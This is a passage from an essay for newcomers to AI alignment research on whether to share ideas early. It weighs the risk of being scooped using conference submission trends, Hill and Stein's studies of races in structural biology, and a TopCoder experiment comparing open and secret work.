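Heesen's model suggests why this could make researchers more secretive. If agents speed up the later stages of a project and the credit for each stage stays the same, researchers' situation shifts from the first column of figures in the table towards the second, where the leader does better by keeping quiet. Researchers would again have a reason to publish if the community gave more credit for the early stages. In the example, giving 24 of the 32 units of credit for the first stage and 8 for the second would be enough.

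The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules in response to AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. For 2027, STOC limited each author to five papers but still received 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the previous two meetings.

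The same problem affects the conferences where alignment researchers publish. ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. Three times as many papers means about nine times as many pairs that could overlap, unless authors also work on a wider range of questions.

STOC's organisers made rules to control the number and quality of papers, but some of these rules also help with credit. Authors must put every paper on arXiv before the submission deadline, which gives each result a public date before reviewers see it. They must also give their names and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work, which might be hard for someone who overheard an idea and handed it to an agent. The protection is weak because reviewers still mainly judge the paper, and it comes too late for someone who has only talked about an idea.

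Faster execution also shortens the time in which someone else could use a shared idea to publish first. Suppose a newcomer describes a project to a listener who needs a month to finish other work. If the project takes six months, as it once would have, the listener has five months left to compete. If it now takes three weeks, the newcomer can post a preprint before the listener has started.

This helps only newcomers who begin promptly and can afford similar agents and computing power. It also depends on how busy the listener is, because a listener who can delegate the experiments to an agent doesn't have to drop another project. The listener would still have to check the results and write them up, so a newcomer who has already started should usually be ahead. Someone who describes an idea to ten people and then leaves it for a term takes a bigger risk than they would have a few years ago.

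### Findings that might speed up AI

Apart from concerns about credit, some researchers withhold work because they worry that certain alignment findings also speed up AI capabilities, since a better understanding of models can help anyone build stronger ones. Others reply that few ideas make much difference to capabilities, and that researchers who are afraid to discuss an idea are likely to overestimate its importance. Companies take the possibility seriously, though commercial motives may play a part. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A newcomer with this worry can ask an experienced alignment researcher privately before posting anything.

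## What studies of scooping and sharing have found

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how often scooping happens and how much it harms the researchers who are scooped in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Perez's reassurance that scoops are rare is based on experience, and Heesen's winner-take-all model is a simplification, so neither can settle these questions.

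### How a protein archive reveals lost races

Scooped projects are hard to count because researchers often abandon them without publishing. It can also be unclear whether one paper scooped another. For example, many economists have studied how a higher minimum wage affects employment, but their methods and settings differ so much that the first paper didn't scoop the rest.

The Protein Data Bank avoids both difficulties. Biologists who work on the same protein usually ask the same question, and 91% of the time they answer it with the same technique. The archive also releases every deposit within a year, so a finished project leaves a record even if its team gives up on publishing it.

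Hill and Stein treated two proteins as the same if their chains of amino acids were at least 50% similar, and got similar results when they counted only exact matches. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of the projects in their sample.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before Leiden did, and the archive released it two months before Leiden's. The two teams had found essentially the same thing, but Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

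Comparing winners with losers measures the effect of losing only if luck largely decides who wins. Winners were somewhat more likely than losers to come from a top-50 university (28% versus 22%), but their records predicted only about 6% more citations than losers' records did. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

### What the losing paper lost

Winning teams published 88% of their projects, and losing teams were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish. Losing papers were 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations over five years. The losing paper therefore received about 44% of the pair's total citations, which is much closer to an even split than to Heesen's winner-take-all assumption.

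Most of the lost citations came from publishing in a less prestigious journal. When both teams published in ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein accounted for which journal each paper was in. Top journals seem to reject most papers that have already lost a race. Of the scooped papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% were already under review when the rival structure came out.

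Alignment researchers don't need an editor's approval to publish a preprint or forum post, so this part of the penalty may be smaller for those who do. But scooped papers also had fewer downloads and Twitter mentions, and alignment researchers depend heavily on that kind of attention.

Scooped papers lost more citations the longer the delay. Papers whose structures came out within about a month of the winner's received as many citations as the winner, while those about eight months behind received roughly half as many. Some of the slowest teams may have had weaker projects, so the delay may not explain the whole gap. The finding for short delays is still encouraging for anyone who has a nearly finished draft when a rival publishes.

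The 21% figure may be slightly too low. Hill and Stein (2024) explain in their *Online Appendix* that some losing teams were working on a large protein and lost the race for only part of it. Also, in about one in six of the 99 races they could check, the structures came out in a different order from the papers, which would shrink the measured difference between winners and losers.

### Losing before the work is finished

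These results come from teams that had already solved their protein, whereas someone who shares an idea early still has most of the work to do. Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 projects in which a team had collected its data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took about 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing. They often used the time to make their paper different from the winner's, by adding structures or focusing on what the protein does. Some also used the winning structure as a template, which made their own easier to solve.

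Their papers still received 28% fewer citations than the winners'. That figure covers only teams that carried on, because teams that gave up before depositing left no record. It therefore shows what can happen to people who follow Scher's advice to finish, but not to those who stop, as Anaeli V. did.

### Newcomers and little-known teams

Hill and Stein followed the scientists for five years after each race. The losers' later work received 20% fewer citations than the winners'. The gap was 34% for novices, whose first publication was at most seven years old, and 16% for everyone else.

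Scooped novices were also 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences. About 41% published again, compared with about 47% of novices who weren't scooped. These departures probably explain part of the 34% gap, since people who stop publishing get no citations for later papers. The estimates after ten years were smaller and too imprecise to show whether the harm lasts.

The figures for novices support the worry that a newcomer with one project has more to lose than a supervisor with twenty. Many of these novices had senior co-authors and a finished result, so a newcomer working alone on an unfinished project could be hurt more than they were.

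Reputation strongly affected how readers divided their citations. Hill and Stein called a team well known if its members' records and university predicted more citations than the median team's.

| Outcome of the race | Winner's share of citations | Loser's share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| The teams are equally well known | 55% | 45% |
| A well-known team beats a little-known one | 65% | 35% |
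| A little-known team beats a well-known one | 46% | 54% |

When a little-known team beat a well-known one, it still received fewer citations. Data quality didn't explain the gap, because the two kinds of team did about equally well on the archive's measures. A newcomer competing with a famous lab is therefore right to expect less credit, but keeping an idea secret wouldn't remove that disadvantage. Working with a well-known collaborator might, although Hill and Stein didn't test this.

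### How often scientists expect to lose

In 2019 Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine they had just finished a very promising project. The 822 who replied guessed how likely a rival was to scoop them before publication and what would happen if one did. The last column of the table covers the races most like the one the survey described, in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser was scooped soon after depositing.

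| | Average guess | All projects in the archive | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025), Hill says of scientists who fear being scooped, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

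The biologists clearly overestimated the harm of being scooped. Their estimate of the risk of being scooped is harder to judge, because they may have counted papers that overlapped with theirs in ways that don't show up in the archive. Only 9% of the people contacted replied, and scientists who worried about being scooped may have been more likely to reply.

The 3% figure also covers only the last few months of a project. For every team scooped after depositing, Hill and Stein found nearly two that were scooped after collecting their data but before depositing, so the risk over a longer stretch of the project could be almost three times as high.

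*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites a 1974 survey by Warren Hagstrom in which nearly two-thirds of scientists had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately or very concerned about being scooped on their current work. The risk for each project could still be low. At a 3% risk per project, a scientist who completes 35 projects has about a 66% chance of being scooped at least once.

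These teams were already secretive. In the 2019 survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never circulated a preprint before journal publication, and most of the losing teams were surprised by a rival near the end of their work. Secrecy didn't stop them from being scooped, but the archive can't show whether they would have lost more often if they had talked about their work.

### How fear of a rival affects the work

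Hill and Stein wrote their second paper mainly to find out whether competition makes scientists rush. They ranked protein structures by how many citations they predicted each would attract, using facts that scientists knew before starting, such as which organism the protein came from. They then compared promising proteins near the top of the ranking with unpromising ones near the bottom.

Promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The lower quality might be because promising proteins are harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures and had less reason to race. The quality of their work fell less as proteins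 became more promising, which suggests that competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations.

Other scientists later made up most of the lost quality, but usually had to repeat the experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that, at $120,000 per structure, this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

Believing that a rival exists can make scientists plan to work faster. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein told some structural biologists that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and told others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to finish the work in 11 months and the second in 17, and the first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Competition shortened the planned time in all ten fields they surveyed. However, the projects were imaginary, and none of the fields was computer science.

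An exaggerated fear of being scooped can therefore damage an alignment project even if nobody else is working on it. Asking around might show that there is no rival, which would give the researcher time to run another experiment. If asking reveals a rival, the researcher may hurry even more, unless the two teams agree to divide the work.

### A contest with and without secrecy

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes an experiment on sharing run on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. The researchers randomly divided 733 people into three groups of similar ability and gave everyone two weeks to solve a problem from Harvard Medical School, which was to write a program that annotates genetic sequences quickly and accurately.

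One group in the contest could read everybody's code as soon as its author submitted it. A second group could see only the scores until the contest ended. A third worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. Each group competed for $2,000. When code was open, half the prize money went to people whose earlier work the best entrants said they had used.

| | Secret throughout | Open in the second week | Open throughout |
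|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort. Fewer people took part in the open group, and those who did reported working about 10 hours, compared with 14 in the secret group. But nearly all of them studied other people's programs, 34 each on average, and they soon converged on the approaches that worked. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the secret group, but its best program was much better.

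The contest's results support both the claim that sharing helps a field solve problems and the claim that it weakens the reward for working hard. The contest paid people when others used their code, so a newcomer can't assume that the reward would hold up as well in alignment, where a researcher may get a citation, an acknowledgement, or nothing.

Copying was also unusually easy. Everyone was already working on the same problem, so Carlini's point about listeners being too busy to take an idea didn't apply. A commentator on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new research, added that TopCoder's slogan, "A Place to Compete", may have discouraged people from sharing.

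Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version only once, so chance could have affected the exact numbers, including the surprisingly high median in the mixed group. The broad trade-off is more convincing because the mixed group fell between the other two on effort, variety and best score.

Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research for policymakers, concludes that early disclosure is probably more useful when people already know an approach that works. Improving an established interpretability method is an example. When nobody has a workable approach, people who don't know what everyone else is trying may explore a wider range of ideas.

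### How much sharing would need to help

Researchers could use these results when deciding whether to share a project. Suppose telling others about it raises the chance of being scooped by 5 percentage points, an illustrative figure that neither pair of researchers measured. The expected loss is that extra risk multiplied by the share of citations a scooped project loses.

| If a scoop costs | Expected loss when sharing adds 5 points of risk | Expected loss when it adds 20 points |
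|---|---|---|
| 21% of citations, as in the protein races | About 1% | About 4% |
| 59%, as the biologists feared | About 3% | About 12% |
| Everything, because the project ends | 5% | 20% |

Even if sharing raises the risk of being scooped by 5 percentage points, it is worthwhile if feedback makes the paper a few per cent more successful. One good conversation could easily do that, for example by revealing a flaw in the main experiment. Being scooped may also harm a novice's later work. If it reduces citations to that work by 34%, the extra 5 points of risk lower the expected citations by about 1.7%.

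The first row is the least reliable guide for someone who has only an idea, because it comes from finished projects. Being scooped at the idea stage may well end the project, as in the last row, but the researcher loses much less work.

The penalty for being scooped may also be different in alignment. Hill and Stein chose structural biology because, as far as they knew, it was the only field where they could estimate that penalty. They suggest that being scooped may hurt more there than in economics, because a protein has one correct structure and the second paper adds less. Alignment questions are often more open, so two teams' papers are less likely to be interchangeable. But alignment moves faster than structural biology, and readers may have turned to other questions by the time a paper comes out eight months late.
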